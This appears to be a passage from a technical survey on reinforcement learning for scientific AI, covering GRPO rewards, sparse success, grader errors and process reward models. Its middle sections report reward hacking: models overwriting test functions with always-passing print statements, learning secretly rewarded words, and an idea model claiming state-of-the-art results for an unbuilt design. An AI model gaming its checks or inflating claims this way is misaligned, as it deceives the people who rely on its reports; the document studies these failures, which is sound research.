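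The team then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group of $G$ rollouts, and the reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$, and 0 otherwise. If the judge ranks four ideas in a clear order, they get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Most groups therefore produce an update. But the average reward is always 0.5, even if all four ideas are worthless, so the reward curve can't show whether the ideas are getting better.

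Three other language models chose the trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When a judge without citation training supplied the rewards instead, the figure was 73.0%, so citation training accounts for only 8.5 of the 31.5 points above an even split. Nobody tested whether any of the ideas worked.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, score each idea separately. They sorted about 100,000 computer-science papers into five classes by average citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. Their reward model takes a research goal and an idea and predicts the class, which determines the idea's score of between 0 and 5 points. The model predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was within one class 90.6% of the time.

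After training on this reward, the share of ideas that a majority of three judges considered impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. The judges' acceptance rates differed widely, with GPT-5.1 accepting 19.9% of the trained model's ideas and GPT-4.1 accepting 81.8%. All three preferred the trained model to the original. But in one winning idea, for detecting attempts to fool face-recognition systems, the model described an architecture full of named modules and claimed that it achieved state-of-the-art results, although nobody had built it. A judge that takes such claims at face value will overrate the idea.

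### Biases in expert reception

Peer reviews arrive within months, which makes them a faster signal than citations. The reward model in *AlphaResearch* (2025) was trained on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and correctly classified 72% of unseen ideas from the following year. An earlier system, *LDC* (2024), had separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. The reviews contained no scores for feasibility or effectiveness, so its developers had Llama 3 supply them after reading each paper and its reviews. Falck and colleagues avoided judges that imitate peer review because they consider the process noisy and short of ground truth.

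Citations have well-known biases. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) lists differences in citation habits between fields, self-citation, and the Matthew effect, by which already prominent researchers get extra attention. Kale and colleagues add that citations may favour dominant paradigms. Predictors can also overfit to papers from prestigious settings. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) tries to reduce this problem with a training method that focuses on the groups of papers where predictions are worst.

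Some of these biases matter less in GRPO. If a popular research goal raises the predicted citations of every idea in a group equally, subtracting the group's average cancels the effect. But if only some of the ideas use fashionable terms, those ideas get an advantage and the policy learns to use the terms more often.

Time-rescaled PageRank may also help, because it reflects long-term influence better than a raw citation count. This score gives more weight to citations from influential papers and adjusts for a paper's age. *MIRAI* (2026) describes an earlier predictor of it.

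No citation formula can count citations a paper has yet to receive. Suppose a paper gets 2 citations a year for ten years and then 60 a year for the next six. On Kale and colleagues' scale, it belongs in the second-lowest class after ten years and in the second-highest after sixteen, when its average is almost 24 a year. A reward model trained at the ten-year mark would treat the idea as weak.

Tong and colleagues recognise this problem with late successes, but their choice of training papers probably makes it worse. They trained Scientific Thinker only on follow-ups to highly cited papers from 2025, so its training did not include reviving the neglected ideas that Patel wants some scientists to keep working on.

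## How rare successes stop reinforcement learning

Even a perfect grader is no use for training a policy that almost never succeeds. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts on the same task, so it learns nothing from a task when every rollout fails. On hard scientific tasks, this can happen so often that a developer pays for thousands of attempts that hardly change the policy.

### How often a group teaches anything

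Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the grader returns only 1 or 0. All $G$ rollouts in a group succeed with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group contains both grades, which is what GRPO needs. The chance of an informative group is therefore

$$P = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

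| Success rate per rollout | Informative groups | Attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't reduce the average number of attempts needed to get an informative group. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 is informative 47% of the time, which works out to 135 attempts per informative group. A success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, however the developer groups them. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the formula and also consider adding attempts to a single group until it contains both grades. At a 1% success rate, this takes 100 attempts on average, and a 90% chance of getting both grades takes about 229.

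Making 104 attempts is a nuisance when a program grades them, but a serious expense when each one needs a laboratory test. At the rough estimate of $80 per protein design from Anthropic's August test, one informative group would cost about $8,300. A DeepSeek-R1-Zero training step has 32 questions, and getting an informative group for each would take about 3,300 tests and cost about $265,000. Even at 11 minutes per experiment, the average in the AISLE laboratories, one machine would need 19 hours to produce a single informative group.

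Most of that money goes to tests that provide no training signal, because 96 of the 104 tests belong to groups with no successes, and GRPO gives every failure in such a group an advantage of zero. A chemist could still learn from those failures, for instance by noticing that one family of molecules never dissolves.

### Uninformative groups in real training runs

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average success rate over many tasks can overstate how many groups are informative. A policy that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest averages 10%, but none of its groups are informative.

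Real runs show a milder version of this. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) describes training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which 83% of rollouts received no reward and 74% of groups had zero advantage. If every problem had the same 17% success rate, only about 48% of groups of four would have zero advantage, so the successes were probably concentrated on the easier problems.

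Li and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight rollouts per question. The share of groups in which every rollout failed peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training, when every rollout succeeded in up to 40% of groups. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that even with 16 rollouts per question, nearly 45% of groups failed completely at the start of training and about 35% at the end.

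Groups in which every rollout succeeds waste computing time, but the policy can already do those tasks. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, groups in which every rollout fails are the bigger problem because they come from tasks the policy has yet to learn. Across different points in training, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that the failed groups held the model back, since a better model would fail fewer problems anyway.

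ether0 shows how this looks in chemistry. DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the reasoning examples for ether0's first stage of training, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues considered throwing out its wrong answers but kept them, because their aim at that stage was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. In its final run ether0 made four attempts per problem. A policy with a 1% success rate would get an informative group only 4% of the time with groups that small.

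At times, up to 90% of ether0's groups were uninformative because their attempts either all failed or all succeeded. One response is to discard these groups and try new problems until the batch is full. If a fraction $f$ of groups is uninformative, this takes $1/(1-f)$ times as many attempts, or ten times as many at 90%. ether0's final run used 768 groups of four attempts per step, so filling one batch could have taken about 30,700 attempts instead of 3,072.

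Fewer groups were informative as the model improved. When the team trained a reaction-prediction model without choosing its problems by difficulty, the share fell from 30% to about 20%. *RLVE*, which describes training environments that adjust their difficulty to the policy, makes the same point about fixed sets of problems.

### Slow starts and dead ends

Even an informative group gives a noisy training signal if it contains only one success. At a 1% success rate, about 96% of the informative groups of eight contain exactly one correct rollout. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and GRPO reinforces everything in it, including any odd phrasing or irrelevant detour. With several correct rollouts, these incidental features would partly cancel out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formalises this problem as a low signal-to-noise ratio.

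How long does it take to get from rare to common success? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the average effect of GRPO on one prompt. With a perfect grader, the success rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $p = 0.01$ the policy improves about 127 times more slowly than at $p = 0.5$, and at $p = 0.001$ about 4,000 times more slowly. Successes are rare, and each update changes the probability of an unlikely answer only a little.

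Real training should be even slower than the equation implies, because the equation gives a successful rollout an advantage of about 10 when the success rate is 1%, while the maximum in a group of eight rollouts is 2.65.

If $p$ is exactly zero, the speed is zero too. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen reasoning a model already produces occasionally, but cannot reliably extend it. An early ether0 experiment seems to contradict this conclusion. The team trained a model on retrosynthesis without any worked examples, and it went from no successes to solving problems correctly.

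The two can be reconciled, since a model can score zero even when its true success rate is one in several thousand. Practice on easier targets may also have improved the model's chances on harder ones, an effect the equation leaves out because it describes one prompt at a time. So a run of failures doesn't prove that a task is beyond the policy, though finding out may take too many attempts to be practical.

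### One grade for a long attempt

Rewards can also be sparse within a single attempt. In ether0's final run, responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and every token in a response got the same advantage. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. At a success rate of 1%, it carries only 0.08 bits on average, because most attempts fail predictably.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps earned or lost the reward. Some older algorithms train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going partway through, but GRPO does not. If an agent designs and runs an experiment correctly but misreads a unit in the last line, GRPO penalises the good design as much as the misreading.

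These mistakes average out over many rollouts, but this takes longer when successes are rare. Suppose half of an agent's rollouts include a control experiment, and the control raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%. It takes about 200 rollouts for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the control raises the chance from 1% to 2%, it takes about 2,400.

Longer attempts also tend to succeed less often. If an agent takes 100 turns, gets each one right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. Fewer than 5% of groups of eight attempts would then be informative. This case is pessimistic because real agents can often recover. But *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes agents that act over many turns, get one reward for the whole attempt, and still produce groups on hard tasks with no successful attempt to reinforce.

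### Rare successes make grader errors worse

As the earlier example of an answer matcher showed, a grader's rewards become less reliable as success gets rarer. The share of rewarded attempts that are really correct is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\rho^{-})}{p\,(1-\rho^{-}) + (1-p)\,\rho^{+}}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ are again the false-positive and false-negative rates. Take a grader that accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of wrong work. At a true success rate of 20%, about 82% of its rewards go to correct work. At 1%, it rewards 90 correct attempts and 495 wrong ones in every 10,000, so the share falls to about 15%. To bring it back to 80%, the grader could accept only about one wrong answer in 440, instead of one in 20.

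These false positives also make training look better than it is to a developer who tracks only the share of informative groups, meaning those that contain both passing and failing grades. At this success rate, 7.7% of groups of eight answers would be informative with a perfect grader, and 38% would be with the imperfect one. In about four-fifths of that 38%, every rewarded answer would be wrong.

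Graders may also be less accurate on the tasks where success is rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a grader without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the grader in the example rejected 49% of correct work, only about 9% of its rewards would go to correct work.

If the errors are random, they should still only slow learning, but in Rad and colleagues' theory they slow it more when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, learning with this grader would start at 36% of its speed with a perfect grader, compared with 82% at a 20% success rate.

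*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments that support this tolerance. A programming model's average test score peaked at 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and at 0.878 when the false positive rate was raised to 50%. However, the score still reached 0.781 when both error rates were 50%, which made the grades unrelated to correctness. The model was therefore probably good at these tasks to begin with, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks with a 1% success rate.

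### Why a flaw is often found first

Grader errors are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. If 2% of rollouts happen to use a trick that the grader always accepts, and 0.1% solve the task, the first rewarded rollout will use the trick about 95% of the time.

Once the model has found a trick that passes the grader, the trick has a head start over real solutions. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer are correct, their model of GRPO converges on the kind that was most common at the start. Their result is about correct answers, but GRPO's update depends only on the grades, so the same should hold for a trick that always passes. A trick such as rewriting the tests in a programming environment may also work on every task, while a real solution to one chemistry problem may be little help with the next.

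*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested which grader flaws do the most damage when a trigger phrase earns a reward even in a wrong answer. The results depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether rollouts containing it were better or worse than average at the real task. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers became even rarer, because correct answers were also earning rewards. The arithmetic model started with a success rate of about 20%, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from. A model that started at 0.1% might not have had enough of them to prevent collapse.

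In another of their experiments, the grader gave full marks to answers that were close to the right number. This flaw is realistic in science, where a grader has to allow for measurement error. Near misses were easier to find than exact answers, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer. Learning stalled because nearly all the rollouts in each group had the same grade, which left little to compare.

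In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) provide the most direct evidence that scarce rewards encourage hacking. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but their own programs failed the replacement tests. After about ten steps they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with simple print statements that always passed, and this soon became their dominant behavior. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

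Wu and Tang then changed how easy it was to earn an honest reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still went back to it. In a second test, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack successfully. The limit made honest rewards scarcer without changing the problems or the flaw, so this is good evidence that the scarcity made the models hack sooner.

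Training does not always make a model exploit a grader's flaws more often. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on programming problems with incomplete tests, where wrong programs kept passing but did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study they cite, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests without first being trained on examples that included hacking. A model has to exploit a flaw at least occasionally before training can reinforce the behavior.

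### Planting a flaw on purpose

In experiments reported in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the reward. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the rewarded words ranged from natural to out of place in such a story.

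| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising, though with 128 stories per step it would have appeared only about once every five steps at first. Prime Intellect concludes that no flaw is rare enough to be safe. That is a strong claim to base on the rarest words. The starting percentages all match counts out of 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" would represent a single story. But the experiment does show that a very rare behaviour can become common within a hundred steps.

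A second set of runs rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow rules, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. A program combined the visible score for following the rules with the hidden score for the word:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{visible}} + w\,r_{\text{hidden}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward. Prime Intellect kept the flaw the same and varied how hard it was to earn the visible score.

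| How the program calculated the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules at once, or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

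The hack took over fastest when the real task was too hard for the model, and fairly fast when the task was too easy to improve on. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the gap between 38 and 77 steps is large.

The way GRPO standardises rewards may explain this. If every rollout in a group gets the same visible score, their rewards differ only by the hidden score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that score's weight $w$. In a group of eight, the only text containing "silver" would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer to a hard problem.

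Extra rules sometimes made the hacking worse. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which should have ruled out "silver", the model hacked more. The ban also ruled out many ordinary words, so the visible score was harder to raise and the hidden reward became the easier way to improve. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also made the hack take off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals may have made related words more likely, though it considers the evidence for this weaker in the larger model.

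## Ways to give the learner more signal

FutureHouse used several methods to deal with rare success when it trained ether0. It trained the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning began, trained specialist models on related tasks, gave half credit for some incomplete answers, and kept returning to problems that had recently produced both right and wrong attempts. All of these methods make informative groups of attempts more common, but each has a drawback.

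### Worked examples and specialists

In a warm start, the model learns to imitate examples before reinforcement learning begins. Narayanan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 reason about a sample of the chemistry problems. They kept a response if it ended in a clearly marked answer in valid SMILES and a judge found the reasoning relevant. Early experiments showed that long reasoning slowed training without making answers more accurate, so they had another model shorten it. The resulting set had 14,021 examples.

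Many of these examples had wrong answers, but they could still help by teaching the format, because ether0's reward multiplied a score for format by a score for accuracy. Suppose a policy uses the right format 10% of the time and gets the chemistry right 5% of the time. If the two are independent, it earns a reward in 0.5% of attempts, and about 3% of groups of six are informative. Once it always uses the right format, it earns a reward in 5% of attempts, and about 26% of groups are informative, even though its chemistry is no better.

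The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the team trained specialist models before training one model on all the tasks. One specialist learned the formula, functional-group and structure-elucidation tasks, another learned all the multiple-choice questions, and each of the others learned a single task. Narayanan and colleagues count seven specialists, although their table of settings lists eight. The solubility specialist trained for 167 steps and the multiple-choice specialist for 6,417. The team found training specialists more reliable than scheduling the tasks within a single run, because it could tune the settings for each specialist separately.

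The team then merged the specialists by distillation, training one model on the outputs of others. It collected correct answers that the specialists had produced throughout their training, filtered them, and kept at most the two latest for each problem. The merged model learned from 186,010 of these answers along with the original examples. It did worse than the specialists on some tasks, including solubility edits, but matched or beat them after a final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

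This approach takes a lot of compute. Training each specialist used 24 to 72 H100 GPUs, and the final round used 384 for four days, or about 37,000 GPU hours. The training also removed the base model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

### Half credit

The specialist for formulas, functional groups and elucidation could earn 0.5 for a molecule that had the right formula but failed any other requirement. Suppose the policy matches the formula in 20% of its attempts but meets every requirement in only 1%. Half credit would then raise the share of informative groups of six from about 6% under pass-or-fail grading to about 74%.

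Half credit can have the same effect on an update as full credit. If one answer in a group of six scores 0.5 and the others score 0, GRPO's standardisation gives it an advantage of +2.24, the same as a lone complete answer would get. The difference matters only when a group contains both complete and half-credit answers. With rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the complete answer gets +1.79 and each half-credit answer gets +0.45.

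Partial credit can also favour the wrong strategy. Suppose a cautious strategy always matches the formula but never includes the requested functional group, while a bolder one gives a complete answer 40% of the time and otherwise gets nothing right. If matching the formula earns half credit, the cautious strategy averages 0.5 and the bolder one 0.4, although only the bolder one ever solves the problem. The ether0 team avoided this in the final round by making all the accuracy rewards pass-or-fail again.

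### Returning to informative problems

The team's other remedy was a buffer of problems that had recently produced an informative group. Each batch came partly from the buffer and partly from the full dataset. A problem from the dataset joined the buffer if its attempts received different grades, and left once its attempts all received the same grade.

The buffer can supply only a limited share of each batch before it runs out. Let $\varepsilon$ be that share, $f_D$ the fraction of dataset problems that turn out uninformative, and $f_B$ the same fraction for the buffer. In each batch, a share $(1-\varepsilon)(1-f_D)$ of the problems joins the buffer and a share $\varepsilon f_B$ leaves it. The buffer doesn't shrink as long as

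$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-f_D}{1-f_D+f_B}$$

If 90% of dataset problems and 50% of buffer problems are uninformative, the limit is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. In a batch of 768 problems, 128 would come from the buffer, and 64 of those would leave it. The other 640 would come from the dataset, and 64 of those would join the buffer. The batch would contain 128 informative groups, compared with about 77 without the buffer, for the same number of attempts. Discarding uninformative groups and trying new problems would fill the whole batch with informative groups but take ten times as many attempts.

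A developer can exceed the limit for a while by filling the buffer in advance. If half of this batch came from the buffer, the buffer would lose about 154 problems per step, so a stock of 10,000 would last about 65 steps. When the ether0 team trained specialists, it took 25% to 50% of each batch from the buffer, and it filled four of the specialists' buffers with problems that had been informative in earlier experiments. In the final round, it took 25% of each batch from a buffer that started empty.

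To test the buffer, the team trained the reaction-prediction specialist with and without it. Without the buffer, the share of informative groups fell from 30% to about 20%. With it, the share soon rose from 30% to between 50% and 60%, and later stayed above 40%. Accuracy on held-out problems also started higher and rose faster with the buffer. The comparison covers only one task and the first few passes through the data, so it is evidence of faster learning but not of a better final model.

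The buffer is much less useful for very hard problems. A problem with a 1% success rate may enter after one lucky attempt, but its next group of four has only a 4% chance of being informative, so it will usually leave immediately. A problem that the policy never solves can't enter.

### Difficulty that adapts to the policy

A program that generates its own problems can make them easier or harder as needed. *RLVE* describes 400 environments that do this. In one, the policy has to sort a list of numbers, and the list gets longer as the difficulty level rises. In another, a program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the policy the derivative, from which the policy has to recover the original function. The program can check the answer without being able to integrate.

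Each environment starts at level 0. When the policy succeeds in at least 90% of its attempts at the highest current level, the environment adds the next level. Once the range reaches a set width, each new level replaces the lowest one. With a width of four, for instance, a policy practising on levels 3 to 6 would move to levels 4 to 7 after mastering level 6.

The developers compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. When the range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered both and soon had no informative groups left. When it covered levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard. The adaptive rule kept the largest share of groups informative. It also matched or beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 on a test that should have favoured the fixed range, because the test problems came from almost exactly those levels.

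Someone could choose a good fixed range of levels by hand for one environment, but hardly for hundreds. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the highest level reached in each environment ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment covered all of these levels but gave worse results for all four models tested. The method is also limited because a policy that can't master level 0 never moves on, and the environment has no easier level.

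Training on a wider variety of environments also helped. The developers trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Accuracy rose with each larger collection, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

The largest experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 hours on the 400 environments raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with its original training data for 3,600 hours added only 0.49 points. Much of this difference may come from the problems being new, so the comparison with fixed ranges is better evidence for adaptive difficulty.

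The developers built all 400 environments by hand, and each needed a difficulty scale on which solving harder problems requires the skills for easier ones. Such a scale is often hard to find in science. In the ether0 formula task, for example, more atoms don't necessarily make a problem harder. A plain chain of twenty carbon atoms satisfies C₂₀H₄₂, while the much smaller C₉H₈O₄ takes more thought. Open-ended tasks such as writing a research report are even harder to order by difficulty, and *RLVE* leaves them to future work.

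### Rubrics as hints

A hint can raise the success rate without changing the problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, show the policy some of the rubric criteria that the judge will use to grade its answer. In a group of $G$ attempts, attempt $i$ sees this share of the criteria:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}} \cdot \frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

Here $t$ is the progress of training, from 0 to 1. The first factor falls from near 1 to near 0, reaching one half at $t_0$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. The second factor gives each attempt in the group a different amount of help. With eight attempts and a rubric of 14 criteria, the attempts early in training get about 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 criteria. At $t_0$ they get 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

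Attempts given more hints tend to score higher, so fewer groups of attempts end in a tie. The training update then leaves out the hints and treats each answer as a response to the question alone. The policy therefore learns to produce answers without hints that it could at first produce only with them.

Zhou and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench-500, a smaller version of the clinical benchmark. But HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and the earlier experiments on rubric training showed that scores could rise while answers got longer and less accurate.

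This method probably also weakens the warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which is the gap between an answer's probability with and without the rubric in the prompt. Training on hinted answers directly narrows that gap, so the gap could keep shrinking after the answers have stopped improving.

### Grading the steps

A data analysis can run without errors and still be scientifically wrong. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a student project on computational biology, describes this problem in the analysis of gene activity. Suppose a laboratory instrument reads twice as much genetic material from one sample as from another. If the analysis compares the raw counts, nearly every gene will seem twice as active in the first sample. Or if an analysis tests 20,000 genes at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests, about 1,000 genes will appear to differ by chance, even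 if none really do. A grader that only checks whether the code runs would pass both analyses, and a grade for the final conclusion wouldn't identify the bad step.

A process reward model is a model trained to score the intermediate steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, built one for scientific problems that involve literature searches or code, including chemistry and biology software. Given the question and the steps so far, Sci-PRM assigns the current step a score between 0 and 1. For steps that use a tool, it was trained to assess three things:

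- **Choice:** whether the tool suits the problem.
- **Execution:** whether the inputs are right, including their units and format.
- **Interpretation:** whether the policy reads the result correctly and makes proper use of it.

For example, a policy might run a suitable solubility program on the right molecules and get scores of −3 and −5. If it concludes that the second molecule is slightly less soluble, it has misinterpreted the scores. They are base-10 logarithms, so the second molecule is a hundred times less soluble.

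To get training data, Zhao and colleagues had strong language models solve problems with real tools, which produced 17,818 attempts containing 86,314 steps. They marked a tool step as bad if its code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds, or if its search found nothing. For the remaining steps, they sampled $K$ continuations from that point and marked the step as good if enough of them reached the known answer:

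$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a] \ge \gamma$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer from continuation $k$, $a$ is the reference answer and $\gamma$ is the required share. A judge also checked tool use during these continuations.

With this method, a sound step can be labeled bad just because the problem is hard. Suppose the rule requires at least four correct continuations out of eight, and a sound step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time. The step would then pass about once in 2,700 tries. The method also needs a reference answer, so it can't label steps in research whose result nobody knows.

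### Scores in place of slow tools

Running the tools again to check each step would often be too slow for training. Some scientific tools, such as programs that search for similar protein sequences, take one to five minutes per run. Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off on biomolecular problems that involved tool calls:

| Judge | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without running the tools | 0.72 seconds | 51% |
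| Qwen3-VL-8B, running the tools | 282.73 seconds | 86% |
| Sci-PRM, without running the tools | 0.76 seconds | 76% |

(The paper's text gives 81% instead of 86% for the judge that ran the tools.) Checking 512 cases one after another would take about 40 hours with the tools and six and a half minutes with Sci-PRM. A laboratory could run many checks at once, but the tools would still need far more computing time than Sci-PRM.

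Across the whole test set, Sci-PRM was only slightly better than general-purpose models at judging tool steps. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.562 on these steps, compared with 0.559 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.534 for GPT-5-Mini. It, too, did much worse on tool steps than on steps without tools, where it scored 0.833.

Sci-PRM also had a high false-negative rate on literature searches. It caught 88% of fabricated papers but accepted only 54% of real ones. If it graded citations alone, the gap $J$ between the average rewards for real and fabricated papers would be about 0.42. A policy might respond by citing fewer papers, or only the kinds that Sci-PRM tends to accept.

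The scores were still useful in training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with different rewards and tested it on questions about laboratory protocols (BioProBench), chemistry (ChemBench) and biomolecules (Mol-Instructions).

| Reward | BioProBench | ChemBench | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
| General-purpose reward model | 66.3 | 63.0 | 39.5 |
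| Reward model for final answers only | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
| Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

Sci-PRM's advantage over the final-answer reward ranged from 0.9 points on BioProBench to 14.4 on Mol-Instructions. Mol-Instructions also supplied some of Sci-PRM's training problems, while BioProBench is not among the sources Zhao and colleagues name. They trained the final-answer model on the same data, so the comparison is fair, but the large gain may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

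Step scores can provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts have average step scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. A final-answer grader would give all four zero. If the reward were the average step score, GRPO would give them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, making the policy more likely to produce attempts like the first and less likely to produce attempts like the last. This helps if the first attempt was closer to a solution, but does harm if it merely looked more scientific.

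### Which added rewards are safe

Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles, because it earned a bonus for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. If the bonus is one point per metre, a loop that goes five metres closer and then five metres back earns five points each time.

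Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ with the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The symbol $\gamma$ now stands for the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent would gain five points on the way towards the goal and lose five on the way back, so circling would earn nothing.

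Over a whole attempt of $T$ moves, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's average reward from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, no other change is safe in general, although a designer who knows more about a particular task may find others that work for it.

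For a language model, the state is the text so far, including any results from tools, and a natural potential is the estimated chance of success from that point. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 when the policy designs a good experiment, and drops to 0.2 when it misreads a unit. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the added rewards are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. The helpful step gets a positive reward and the harmful one a negative reward, and the three rewards sum to −0.3.

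In ordinary GRPO, however, these rewards would have no effect. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so each would receive the same total of −0.3, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it. The rewards can help only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit, which matters most in long research tasks. Crediting each step with all the rewards from that point on subtracts the estimated chance of success at that step from the final result. A success from an unpromising position then earns more credit than one from a promising position.

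Most process rewards score how good a step looks rather than how much it improves the situation, so a policy can collect more reward by adding good-looking steps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for ordinary reinforcement learning, where direct shaping rewards the current value of a state and potential-based shaping rewards an increase in that value.

Sci-PRM chooses the best of several finished attempts by adding up each attempt's step scores and subtracting a fixed penalty per step. If the penalty is 0.1, an attempt with four steps that score 0.9 each gets 3.2, while one with eight steps that score 0.6 each gets 4.0. The rule therefore picks the longer attempt, although each of its steps is weaker. Used as a training reward, the same rule would encourage padding. Averaging the scores would remove the reward for length itself, but a policy could still raise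 its average by adding easy steps that score close to 1.

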